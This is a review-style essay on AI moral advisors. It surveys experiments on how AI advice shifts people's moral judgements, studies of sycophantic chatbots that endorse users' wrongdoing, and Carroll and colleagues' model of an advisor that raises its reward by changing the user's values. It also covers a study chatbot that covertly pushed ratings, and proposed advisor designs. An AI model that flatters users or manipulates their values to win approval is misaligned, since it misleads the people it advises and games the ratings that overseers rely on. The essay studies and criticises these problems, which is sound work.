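In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff (2026) found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, made up to nine decisions. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, which was two or three sentences long and included a short reason, and Wolff labelled it as coming from an AI or a human moral expert. Advice to follow a moral rule raised the odds of a rule-following choice by 75% with the AI label and 78% with the human label. For a typical participant and decision, the probability of that choice rose from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label.

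Participants' choices matched the AI's advice 54.8% of the time and the expert's 54.1%. It would be easy to conclude that most people followed the advice, but Wolff had chosen its direction at random, so someone who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. The effect of the advice is the gap between people advised one way and people advised the other:

gap = 2 × (share of choices that match the advice − 50%)

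This gives about 10 percentage points for the AI and 8 for the expert, close to the 9 points that McDonald and colleagues' corrected estimate implies for gain-and-loss wording. A few of the decisions, such as whether to take a train or a bus, were not moral.

Because the text was the same under both labels, the study shows that the label made little difference. A real friend or a chatbot that knew the participant and could answer her objections might be more persuasive than the text was under either label.

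Wolff's second study found similar effects on everyday dilemmas, whether the advice was altruistic or selfish. In the third, people received conflicting advice from an AI and a human. They chose based on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either source.

The fourth study is closest to a user who already has a view. People decided first, then read advice, then decided again. When the advice opposed their first decision, they switched to match it 13.1% of the time if it came from the AI and 16.7% if it came from the human, a difference that was not significant. Some of this switching was probably noise, since Wolff's model estimates that 3–7% of people changed their decisions in everyday dilemmas even when the advice agreed with them.

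The direction of the advice mattered more than its source. About 30% of the people who had chosen selfishly switched after altruistic advice, while about 11% of those who had chosen altruistically switched after selfish advice. In the bridge case, 10 of the 31 people who had approved of the push changed their minds after advice against it, compared with 5 of the 103 who had disapproved and were then advised in favor of it. These figures may overstate the effect of conventional advice. If people sometimes pick the wrong option by accident, those mistakes make up a larger share of the less popular answers, and people who correct them will seem to have followed the advice.

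A well-tuned advisor would oppose its user much less often than these advisors did. Suppose its record of the user's values is wrong in 8% of cases, about the error rate that would explain the reversals on sacrificial dilemmas, and it persuades 15% of the users it wrongly opposes. Users would then adopt its mistake in about 1% of all cases. This effect is small for a single piece of advice, but it could grow if the advisor repeated the advice for years and treated each changed answer as confirmation that its record was right.

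### Why people can distrust advice and still follow it

People say they distrust AI moral advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Myers and Everett (2025) with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI advisor's decision expected to disagree with that advisor in future more than they would with a human.

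This is compatible with Wolff's results, because advice can influence people even when they have less trust in its source. Someone may rate an AI below a human advisor and still find in its reply a point they hadn't considered. Their opinion of the source may then matter little. People also can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed, and most of Krügel and colleagues' participants believed the advice had made no difference.

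Comparisons between individuals partly support this explanation. Ikeda found that trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced people, and in Wolff's first study acceptance of AI did not predict who followed the advice. But in Wolff's third study, where people saw advice from an AI and a human together, people more accepting of AI were more likely to use the AI's advice. Attitudes to AI may therefore matter more when people also have advice from another source. In Ikeda's study, people who worry about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts. These people may also be the most likely to want a moral advisor.

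Distrust could still matter outside the laboratory. Participants in these experiments received advice they hadn't asked for, whereas people who distrust AI moral advice can choose not to use it. Distrust may therefore limit how many people an advisor influences without weakening its influence on those who use it.

### Whether the changes last

Someone can go along with an argument during a survey and return to her old view the next day. A change in her values should last, and should also affect how she judges cases the advisor never discussed.

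For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall welfare. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers measured how far each person leaned towards rules and towards welfare.

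| Difference between the two groups | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Leaning towards welfare | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

Each group leaned towards its own chatbot's principles. The differences shrank by about 40% and 25% in two weeks, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. The remaining differences are still large for a single round of discussions, but they may partly reflect memory, because people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot may have recalled their conclusion when they saw the dilemma again.

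In the second study, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone, and then rated 11 proposed policies, such as legal euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and this stronger leaning was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the policies. The welfare-based chatbot had no such effect. This suggests that the influence spread to topics the chatbot had not discussed. However, the researchers randomised only the chatbot, so other differences between people could partly explain the link between their moral leanings and their views on policy. They also asked about the policies in the same session, so the study did not test whether the change lasted. The first study did, but neither showed a lasting change on new topics.

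Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim on weaker evidence in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The researchers followed 47 of them for 14–16 days. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 6.8 on average, and the low ones, which only 26 people had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

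But extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average when people answer again, because some of them were extreme by accident. The chatbot always pushed in that same direction. If these ratings were as noisy as those of sacrificial dilemmas, which had an average test-retest correlation of 0.66, we would expect:

second rating = average + 0.66 × (first rating − average)

With an average of 6.1, the high ratings would fall to about 7.0 and the low ones would rise to about 4.2 even without persuasion, which would account for roughly two-thirds of the change. The real share may be smaller, since acts that nearly everybody condemns would keep their high ratings. Teng and colleagues also report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The neutral conversations are a poor check on it because their first ratings averaged close to the middle. A better control would have been equally extreme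 ratings that no chatbot had tried to change.

The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts. Punishment is a separate judgement, but a change in people's values would probably have affected it too.

Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, since earlier research found that social conformity fades within about three days. Their experiment had no human persuader, so it can't support that comparison.

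### Chatbots that agree with their users

Some chatbots influence people by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers other members had judged to be at fault. In 51% of these cases, the models answered that the writer was not at fault.

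In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeing chatbot or one that did not simply take their side. On a seven-point scale, those with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher, and were more willing to use it again. The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may help explain the effect. The version of the research that Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* included a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

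The experiment compares two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people more self-critical. It also measured intentions straight after the conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which 1,400 Americans either had 12 conversations over three weeks with an agreeing, challenging or neutral chatbot, or used no chatbot. Its main finding is about how people experience contact with other people, so it adds little evidence on whether their moral values change.

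An advisor can follow a user's values without agreeing with what she did. If she cares about honesty but has lied to her flatmate, an advisor that follows her values should tell her she was wrong. A chatbot that agreed with her would excuse the lie, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that she would rate it higher.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises a similar concern about whole populations. It reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and suggests that if a chatbot adopts its users' moral leaning, its advice may strengthen that leaning. Nobody has yet shown this strengthening over time.

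### When an advisor can raise its score by changing the user

Developers often train AI systems to earn high scores from users or paid raters. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show what can go wrong when the system can also change the person scoring it. In their model, the score for an action depends on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time of judging, and each action can alter these. The designer therefore has to decide whether to use the person's judgement from before or after the change.

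Suppose a user has pledged to give a tenth of her income to charity and is falling behind. She asks her advisor about it twice. Each time, the advisor can remind her of the pledge or reassure her that she already does enough. One reassurance is enough to relax her standards, and they stay relaxed. These are her scores for each reply:

| Reply | Judged by her original values | Judged by her relaxed values |
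|---|---|---|
| Remind her of the pledge | 1 | −3 |
| Reassure her | −2 | 5 |

The best policy for the advisor depends on which values the designer uses to score the two replies:

| Values used for scoring | Remind her twice | Reassure her twice |
|---|---|---|
| Her original values | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 |
| Her values when she receives each reply | 1 + 1 = 2 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Her values at the end | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

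The advisor should remind her if it is judged by her original values, but it does better under either of the other two methods if it reassures her, because the first reassurance makes her like being reassured. A training process that favours high-scoring replies could produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, and the user would sincerely report at the end that she was satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues liken common ways of training chatbots on people's ratings to the last method, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Their examples and the numbers here are invented, so they show only that the problem can arise. Cheng and colleagues' experiment makes the problem more realistic, because the chatbot that made people more certain they were right also got higher ratings.

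Making the advisor plan only one reply ahead would help if it scored each reply by her values when she received it. It would then remind her, since 1 is better than −2. But if it scored the reply by her values afterwards, it would still reassure her, since 5 is better than 1. Short planning can also hide harm that appears only later, as when a website gains clicks from misleading headlines and then loses its readers' trust.

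An advisor that always used her original values would keep pushing her back to the pledge, even if she later had good reasons to reduce it. It could also change her in ways that make her miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored everything by his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing.

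Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find a flaw in each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Suppose that, for the user with the pledge, silence scores zero and doesn't change her values. She would then get no advice, because reminders would score below zero by her relaxed values and reassurance would score below zero by her original ones. A mixture of the two would also score below zero by one set of values or the other.

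### Influence and manipulation

Human advisors also change the people they advise. Good teachers and therapists often hope to do so, and a friend who listens to the parent's worries about the job may change what the parent cares about. In Wolff's experiments, advice labeled as human influenced people as much as advice labeled as AI. Influence alone is therefore no reason to reject an AI advisor. An advisor that never changed anyone couldn't help a user who wanted to think better.

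The reply is less convincing when the advisor's score depends on the user's approval. Flatterers and salespeople have similar incentives, and people have learned to be wary of them. But a friend usually has other reasons for what she says, and may be honest even when it will make the other person angry. A company could also give the same system to millions of users, whose values might then all shift in the same direction.

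Neither the user's approval after the change nor the scores can show whether the influence was acceptable. Both good teaching and successful manipulation can produce approval. The scores in the example would fit equally well if the pledge had been ruining the woman's health and a therapist had helped her to be less hard on herself. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that, in their own examples, a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

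The difference must therefore be in how the change came about. Influence is acceptable if it works through facts and arguments that the user can examine, and if she would still accept the change after learning how the advisor chose them. It is manipulation if it depends on her not knowing this, or on flattery or pressure that gets around her judgement. By this standard, Teng and colleagues' chatbot was manipulative, because its users did not know that it had instructions to push their ratings up or down. An advisor can also manipulate someone using only true statements. It would be manipulating the woman if it told her only about the strain on her budget and left out the people her donations help because mentioning them lowered its score.

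Researchers could test for part of this by telling a random half of users how the system selected its advice and checking whether those users' judgements still changed. Krügel and colleagues told participants only that the advice came from a chatbot, which made little difference. A user who learned that the advisor had chosen its arguments to win her approval would have a much better reason to discount them.

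## Ways to advise a person whose moral judgements change

An advisor whose user has given conflicting answers could base its advice on her earlier judgement, her later one, a weighted mixture of the two, or the judgement she would reach after thinking the matter over. Giubilini and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty. She phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. Then she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel, and visits them less often.

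Suppose Alex's firm offers her a project that would mean working through the next holiday, and she asks her advisor whether she ought to accept. She refused a similar offer two years ago and accepted one last month.

### When neither answer deserves trust

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who measured how often people reverse their verdicts within a week, argue that an unexplained reversal undermines both answers. Two incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, so without other evidence of which one is, the person has no good grounds for relying on either. They compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, which many philosophers think should make both less confident. A person who reverses is disagreeing with herself, so she can't dismiss the other side as less competent. She can discount one answer only if she gave it in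 conditions that distort judgement.

They apply the argument to a hospital with one free ventilator and several patients who need it. If an ethicist chooses one patient today but would probably choose another in a few days without learning anything new, it is hard to see why anyone should act on today's choice. They add that judgements need to be more reliable when a mistake would do more harm.

The main objection is that a person can answer again. Suppose she has a settled view and each answer has a 7.6% chance of error, the rate that would explain the reversals in their study. If two answers to a yes-or-no question conflict, exactly one is right, so they cancel out. A third answer then decides between them and will be right about 92% of the time.

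Asking the person again doesn't help if she has no settled view. If people reverse their judgements only when they are choosing at random, then someone who gives two conflicting answers was choosing at random, and a third answer would be no better a guide to her values than the first two. The advisor should then tell her that her own values don't seem to decide the question.

Alex's situation is different because she gave her answers two years apart and started a new job in between. The argument applies to her only if nothing that happened in that time justifies the change in her answers.

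### Legitimate change and noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes caused by tiredness, inattention or bias. This is better than always trusting the earlier answer or always the later one. If Alex accepted last month's project at midnight after a 14-hour day, her earlier refusal may be the better guide, but if she had spent weeks thinking about what she wants from her career, her acceptance is the better guide.

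Keswani and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell why a person's judgements change. Some people in their kidney study came to rely on fewer features. If they were getting tired, a system should trust their early answers, but if they were working out what mattered to them, it should trust the later ones. Other people kept using many features. Their preferences may still have been forming, in which case the system should keep asking questions. Or they may have wanted to weigh every case afresh, in which case it could follow their current preferences and point out the contradictions.

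Some changes don't fit either description. Alex may have got used to missing visits, as people get used to a noisy street, without ever deciding that her family matters less. No argument persuaded her, but the change isn't a random error either, since it lasts and affects what she wants. One test of whether the change is legitimate is whether she accepts it once she notices it, but that is another judgement that could change.

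### The judgement she would reach on reflection

A system could instead try to predict what its user would think in better conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, begin with a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose training an AI on such a surgeon's judgements in hundreds of sample cases, then correcting its predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon could be more confident in his choice if the corrected prediction matched it. If it didn't, he would have reason to think again or ask for help.

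Each correction needs its own experiments. Researchers could measure how order and wording affect answers, so that the AI can predict how people would judge a case after seeing both versions. They could give people more information and record how their judgements change. To reduce bias, they could hide features such as race, although a postcode might still reveal it. To detect confusion, they could describe patients by three features and then by nine, and check whether one feature becomes much more important.

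Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say this doesn't impose outside standards, because most people already accept that moral judgements shouldn't rest on ignorance or bias. They take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would find the death penalty unacceptable if they knew more about it.

For Alex, such a system could supply facts she lacks, such as how much her parents mind the missed visits and whether refusing the project would really harm her career. But she might still be torn. Even when equally well informed, she might choose the project after a year spent mostly with colleagues and refuse it after a year spent mostly with her parents, without making a mistake in either case. The main objection to this approach is therefore that reflection may not lead to a single answer. The corrections may also remove reasonable responses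 to context, which, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge, can be hard to distinguish from confusion.

### Giving past and future selves a say

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person whose values change as a group of selves who must share decisions. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among its members. The head may give her own preferences some extra weight but must also consider her colleagues'. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he discusses the decision to become a parent, which can change a person's values. Future selves must have some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may also have a claim, because their sacrifices helped put the present self where she is.

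In its simplest form, the calculation is a weighted average:

value of an option = (past weight × past self's score) + (present weight × present self's score) + (future weight × future self's score)

Here are some made-up scores for Alex's two options:

| | Alex two years ago | Alex now | Alex in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the project | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Decline it | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The future scores come from two different versions of Alex. If Alex accepts, she will probably become more devoted to her career and be glad she did. If she declines, she will stay closer to her family and be fairly glad about that.

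With weights of 0.2 for her past self, 0.5 for her present self and 0.3 for her future self, accepting scores 6.1 and declining scores 6.2, so she should decline. If the past weight falls to 0.1 and the present weight rises to 0.6, accepting scores 6.5 and declining scores 5.9, so she should accept. The advice depends on how much weight her past self gets, which can't be determined from her scores. An advisor would also have to put the scores of different selves on a common scale and forecast how each option would change her.

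The strongest objection to weighting is that a person may have had good reasons to abandon her old values. Suppose Alex grew up believing that daughters should always put their parents first, and later concluded that this was unfair to women. It would be odd to give the old belief a fifth of the vote. The sacrifices Alex made when she was younger might earn her younger self some consideration, but they don't make the old belief more likely to be right. Weighting therefore works better when a person's priorities have shifted than when she has corrected a mistake. It also doesn't filter out noise, so an advisor would first have to decide which of Alex's answers expressed a real view.

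A clear advantage of giving past values some weight is that an advisor can less easily justify its advice by changing the person's values. Pettigrew also applies his approach to nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it, but Paul and Sunstein objected that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. Similarly, an advisor that persuaded Alex to care more about work could more easily cite her later satisfaction as proof of good advice if her earlier values were ignored.

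### A list that Alex updates herself

The simplest advisor stores the values Alex enters until she changes them. If she put family above career when she set it up two years ago, it will advise her to decline the project. It needs very little information about her, but it cannot detect changes in how she lives.

Alex may also notice a change too late to update the list, as Liu and colleagues warn. If the job offer prompts her to review it, the new entry may only record how she feels that evening. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, add that users may feel their moral work is done once they have set up the advisor.

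An old entry can still be useful. If Alex has drifted away from her family through habit, her statement from two years ago may remind her of something she would still endorse. Before basing advice on the entry, the software should therefore show it to her with its date and ask whether she still agrees. Her answer would not be conclusive, since people can defend opinions they never held when a form misreports their views, but she would know what the advice was based on.

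A chatbot that keeps notes on its user between conversations has a similar list, except that the software writes the entries. Suppose it stored "family comes first" after Alex asked for help with her father's birthday. Whether that note later misleads the chatbot depends partly on whether the note has a date and whether a later remark replaces it or is stored beside it. It also matters whether Alex can see and delete the note, and whether the chatbot tells her when it relies on it. Otherwise, a passing remark could affect its advice for years without her knowledge.

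### Recent choices or the whole record

An advisor that learns from choices doesn't need Alex to update anything, but its designer has to decide how much her old choices count. Suppose she faced one conflict between work and family each month for two years, and chose family nine times in the first year and four times in the second.

A model that treats all variation as noise assumes that one fixed preference lies behind all 24 choices. She chose family 13 times, or 54% of the time, so it advises her to decline. A more careful version would correct for accidental choices. If a share *e* of the recorded choices are slips, then:

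corrected share = (recorded share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

With *e* at 7.6%, the correction raises the share only from 54% to 55%. It can't detect a trend because it uses just the total.

A model that favours recent choices reduces the weight of each choice as it ages. If her choices were spread evenly within each year, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Time for a choice to lose half its weight | Weighted share of family choices | Advice on the project |
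|---|---|---|
| No loss of weight | 54% | Decline |
| Two years | 51% | Decline |
| One year | 47% | Accept |
| Three months | 36% | Accept |

The advice reverses depending on which time period the designer chooses. A short period lets the model adapt quickly but leaves less evidence. With a three-month period, the 24 choices provide only about as much information as nine equally weighted ones, so the model could easily treat a few busy weeks as a change of values.

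Even the difference between the two years could be due to chance. If Alex's 13 family choices had fallen at random across the 24 months, the two years would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. So a model could reasonably treat the difference as noise, although most people who knew about her new job would suspect a real change.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that giving more weight to recent choices suits legitimate change, while methods that allow for noise suit random variation. They also mention methods for people who are still discovering what they want, designed to match the preferences those people eventually form. Each method works well only if the designer already knows why the person's choices vary. Favouring recent choices also gives more weight to those the advisor has influenced.

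### iSAGE and the two readings of Alex's life

Giubilini and colleagues propose an advisor called iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". It would be a language model adapted to one person with material she selects, such as her reflections on ethical questions, social media posts and conversations about moral dilemmas. She could also connect it to her calendar, email and financial records. To protect her privacy, the model could run on her own device. It would tell her what someone with her history seems to value most and would probably do now.

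In Giubilini and colleagues' example, iSAGE detects that Alex's visits are getting further apart and suggests scheduling video calls with her parents before her trips. It also tells her that family and loyalty have become less important to her over the past year, compared with career and success. Alex can then decide whether she wants this change. The system might also forecast how her character will develop, so she could try to slow or speed up the change.

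These observations rest on two different explanations, and her fewer visits are evidence for either. She may still put family first but be failing to act on it, which would support advising her to protect the holiday. Or family may have become less important to her, in which case her conduct may fit her values quite well, and this would support advising her to accept the project.

To decide between them, iSAGE would need data on what Alex could have done as well as what she did. Suppose she had 40 free weekends in the first year and visited her parents on ten of them. In the second year she had only 12 free weekends and visited on three. Her visits fell by 70%, but in both years she went home on a quarter of her free weekends. That suggests the job reduced her opportunities more than her wish to go, although keeping the job was also a choice. Her messages might help too. If she often apologises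 for missing visits and tries to rearrange them, her values have probably changed less than the fall in visits suggests.

Giubilini and colleagues want iSAGE to report its confidence and explain which factors it used and how it weighted them. But iSAGE might assign a 90% probability to Alex accepting the project and only a 50% probability to accepting being consistent with her values. If it reported only the first figure, she might mistake a prediction of her behaviour for advice. Giubilini and colleagues cite research by Dong and colleagues in which language models predicted people's preferences from descriptions of them, with more than 80% accuracy when their confidence was high. That is encouraging, but a prediction of someone's preference is easier to check than a judgement about whether her values have changed or she is failing to live up to them.

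The main advantage of iSAGE is that it doesn't rely on memory. People tend to remember their past choices in ways that flatter them, so Alex may sincerely believe she visits as often as ever. Dates in her calendar can correct that.

Giubilini and colleagues also discuss several dangers. An environmentalist who learns that she has fallen short of her ideals might give up on them. Similarly, if Alex learned from iSAGE that she was becoming more career-minded, she might stop resisting the change, and the forecast would come true because she had heard it. The system would also rely mostly on what it can measure. It could count her visits but might not detect that she spent all of them answering work emails.

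### Asking for reasons and asking questions

Another option is for the advisor to ask Alex for her reasons whenever her answers conflict, since her choices alone don't reveal them. For example, it could remind her that she refused a similar project two years ago and ask what is different now.

If she replies that her parents will be abroad during the holiday, her circumstances have changed but her values may not have. The advisor can support accepting the project and keep family at the top of its record. If she says she has decided to put her career first for a few years and has discussed it with her parents, the advisor should update the record. If she says she doesn't know and is exhausted, the advisor should leave the record unchanged for now and suggest she wait a day before answering the firm.

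This design is weakened by the fact that people can invent reasons without realising it. The advisor can partly check for this by using a user's stated reason to predict another of her choices. If she says she would give up a holiday for a project because it will decide her promotion, she should be less willing to give one up for a project that won't. If she would do so anyway, the promotion probably wasn't her whole reason. The advisor also has to judge which past cases are similar enough to raise, and most users would soon tire of an advisor that questioned every small difference.

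Lara and Deckers propose a more thorough kind of questioning. As Landes and colleagues describe it, their Socratic assistant would supply relevant facts, help the user clarify her concepts, point out faults in her logic, and detect biases. It would also help her put a decision into practice by telling her what other people have done in similar situations. It would ask why she holds a view, what she means by a word, and whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. The assistant has no list of her values and doesn't tell her what to do.

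The advisor might ask Alex what she means by loyalty. She could mean being with her parents, providing for them in old age, or keeping her promises to both them and her firm. It might then ask whether she promised to come home this year and whether anybody else could do the project. It stores no values that could go out of date.

But the advisor depends on what Alex tells it. If she says that she visits "most holidays", it has no calendar to check that against. This is why Giubilini and colleagues object that such designs rely too heavily on introspection. They also worry that judging users by the logic of their arguments leaves too little room for emotion. Alex may miss her parents badly, and that is relevant even if she can't turn it into an argument.

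Questions can also influence her. The order in which people consider moral cases affects their judgements, so an assistant that first asked about her parents' loneliness might lead her to a different decision from one that first asked about her ambitions. The assistant would reduce this effect by asking about both and varying which came first on different days. If her conclusion kept changing with the order of the questions, that would be a sign she hadn't settled the matter.

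### An advisor for one profession

Liu and colleagues suggest avoiding much of the problem by building advisors for a single field. Their example is an advisor for doctors. Medicine already has a widely used set of ethical principles (respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), professional ethicists who could help design the system, and large amounts of data. A doctor might consult such an advisor when a patient whose ability to make decisions is in doubt refuses a treatment that would clearly help.

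The values in this design come mainly from the profession, so one doctor's bad week doesn't change them. But the principles conflict, and somebody still has to decide how to weigh autonomy against benefit in a particular case. If the system learned this from past decisions, it would also learn their faults. Liu and colleagues point out that an advisor for police officers shouldn't learn how to treat Black citizens from the history of policing.

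They also describe the failure of IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments. It made some unsafe recommendations, and because its only aim was to maximise disease-free survival, it couldn't take account of what individual patients valued. IBM shelved the project in 2020. An ethics advisor would have the harder job of balancing several aims.

Such a system could do little for Alex. If she were a doctor and the project were a hospital shift, it could tell her whether patients would be at risk without her, but not how much her parents should count. The surgeon's advisor that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose is a compromise, since it deals with one kind of decision but learns from the user's own judgements. In a narrow field, researchers can list most of the relevant features and test how each affects the answers, which they couldn't do for everything a person might ask about her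 life.

### Whether second-order values are steadier

Second-order values are values about one's own values or how to handle them, such as wanting to be consistent or to become less ambitious. If they are more stable than ordinary moral values, an advisor could use them to decide which of a person's conflicting judgements to follow.

Liu and colleagues doubt that the values a person says she would like to have are a secure foundation for advice, because they think she is no less biased when she states those than when she states the values she already has.

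There is little direct evidence on how stable second-order values are. The closest comes from the *Moralized Rationality* scale, because valuing logic and evidence partly means valuing a particular way of forming one's views. The scale's retest correlations were towards the upper end of the range for moral questionnaires, but so were some for ordinary moral values, such as purity. The correlations therefore don't show that second-order values are unusually stable.

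Not everyone wants to be consistent. Some people in *Fallible but improvable* knowingly kept conflicting answers. Even a stable wish for consistency doesn't determine what Alex should do, because she could become consistent either by going home more often or by admitting that her career now comes first.

A second-order value is more useful when it tells the advisor how to treat a change. For example, Alex might ask it not to record a new priority until she has confirmed it twice, a month apart. Or she might ask for a warning if she visits her parents fewer than four times in a year. These instructions allow for her values to change, but she could change the instructions too. If she turns the warning off because it has become annoying, she may have made a considered decision, or she may be doing what she wanted the warning to prevent. The advisor could ask her to wait a week before it removes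 the warning, although she would have to agree to that rule in advance.

### Prompting thought instead of deference

Landes and colleagues argue that an advisor should help its users think rather than expect them to take its word. They distinguish deference from inspiration. If a man tells his friend that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, he has prompted her to find out for herself. They call advisors that encourage deference "authority machines" and those that encourage thought "inspiration machines". They put Giubilini and Savulescu's 2017 advisor in the first group, and the Socratic assistant and iSAGE in the second.

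They oppose deference on moral questions for several reasons. A person who has only been told that an act is wrong may not understand why, and so may not know what to do in a new case. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community that leaves moral thinking to a few authorities is less likely to notice when those authorities are wrong. Finally, good character takes practice, and someone who always follows advice avoids the hard part of it.

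Part of the argument depends on what the advisor is for. Landes and colleagues want it to improve people's moral motivation, so they don't count it as a success if a user does the right thing only because the software told her to. But a diner who wants to avoid factory-farmed meat already has the motivation and may only need to know where the restaurant buys its chicken. Relying on a reliable source for that does her no harm.

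Their distinction is useful when the user's values are unstable. An authority machine has to describe her values accurately, or it will give her bad advice, but a prompt can help even when it is mistaken. In one of Landes and colleagues' examples, a scientist's colleague always jokes that she has got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes the scientist check, and she finds an error. Similarly, iSAGE might wrongly tell Alex that her priorities have changed, and she might look through her calendar and realise how little she has seen of her parents. A mistaken prompt could still mislead her if she accepts it without checking.

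Whether a user checks the advice or defers to it may not depend on the designer's intentions. Landes and colleagues recognise that a pointed question can work as an instruction, and that a plain statement can make someone think. Even iSAGE's usual reply includes what a person like the user would probably do, which somebody in a hurry could treat as an order. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, most people thought the chatbot's advice hadn't affected their judgement, so users may misjudge how much they defer. If an advisor plays down its authority too much, people may not think its questions are worth answering.

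Liu and colleagues also object that a person who can tell good moral advice from bad must already know what good advice looks like, so she hardly needs the advisor. But it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to find one. Alex may never have thought of asking the firm to delay the project by a week, yet still see at once that this would solve her problem. This reply works best for an advisor that explains its advice, because a verdict without reasons gives her little to recognise.

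Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare moral advisors to satellite navigation. They note that drivers sensibly trust navigation systems even when their instincts disagree, and hope that people will use moral AI in a similar way. They think critics exaggerate the risk that users will lose their moral skills. Landes and colleagues use the same comparison, but reply that drivers who depend on navigation apps are slower to learn their way around. They think losing the ability to read a map matters little, because that skill is only a means to an end, but that moral skill is valuable in itself.

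Each lesson is reasonable for a different kind of decision. The surgeon's patients need him to choose well at 3 a.m., and at that moment this matters more than his moral development. Alex is partly deciding what kind of daughter she wants to be, and the decision would lose much of its value if an advisor made it for her.

### What researchers have tested

Most of these designs are only proposals. Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution purely theoretical and say that nobody has yet tested whether language models can provide this kind of personal moral guidance. Landes and colleagues compare designs by argument and report no experiment with users. Liu and colleagues' advisor for doctors is also a proposal.

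Most of what researchers have tested concerns how to learn from people's choices. Keswani and colleagues cite training methods that favour recent choices or allow for noise, but they trained standard models and measured how instability affected them. They didn't test whether the other methods would have done better. The nearest evidence on asking people for their reasons comes from the 20 interviews about kidney allocation, in which people, not software, asked the questions.

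Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had begun the groundwork for their system by asking people which features should decide who gets a kidney. Most agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should count, and that race, religion and wealth should not. They disagreed about whether having dependants or a criminal record should count. The later steps, in which the system would correct for ignorance and confusion, were still largely suggestions for experiments.

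Of these methods, the hand-updated list has come closest to being tested directly, in Park and colleagues' study of matched chatbots, but the study's single short session left no time for anyone's values to change.

A useful trial would have to last for months and compare several designs. Researchers could give some people an advisor that favours recent choices, some an advisor that asks for reasons, and some no advisor. Everyone would judge a few cases several times during the trial, and the group without an advisor would show how much people's judgements change anyway. At the end, participants could review advice from each design, without knowing which design it came from, and say which advice they would still accept. The researchers would also need to ask participants at the start how they wanted the advisor to handle a change of mind. Otherwise, a design could score well simply by persuading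 people to approve of it.
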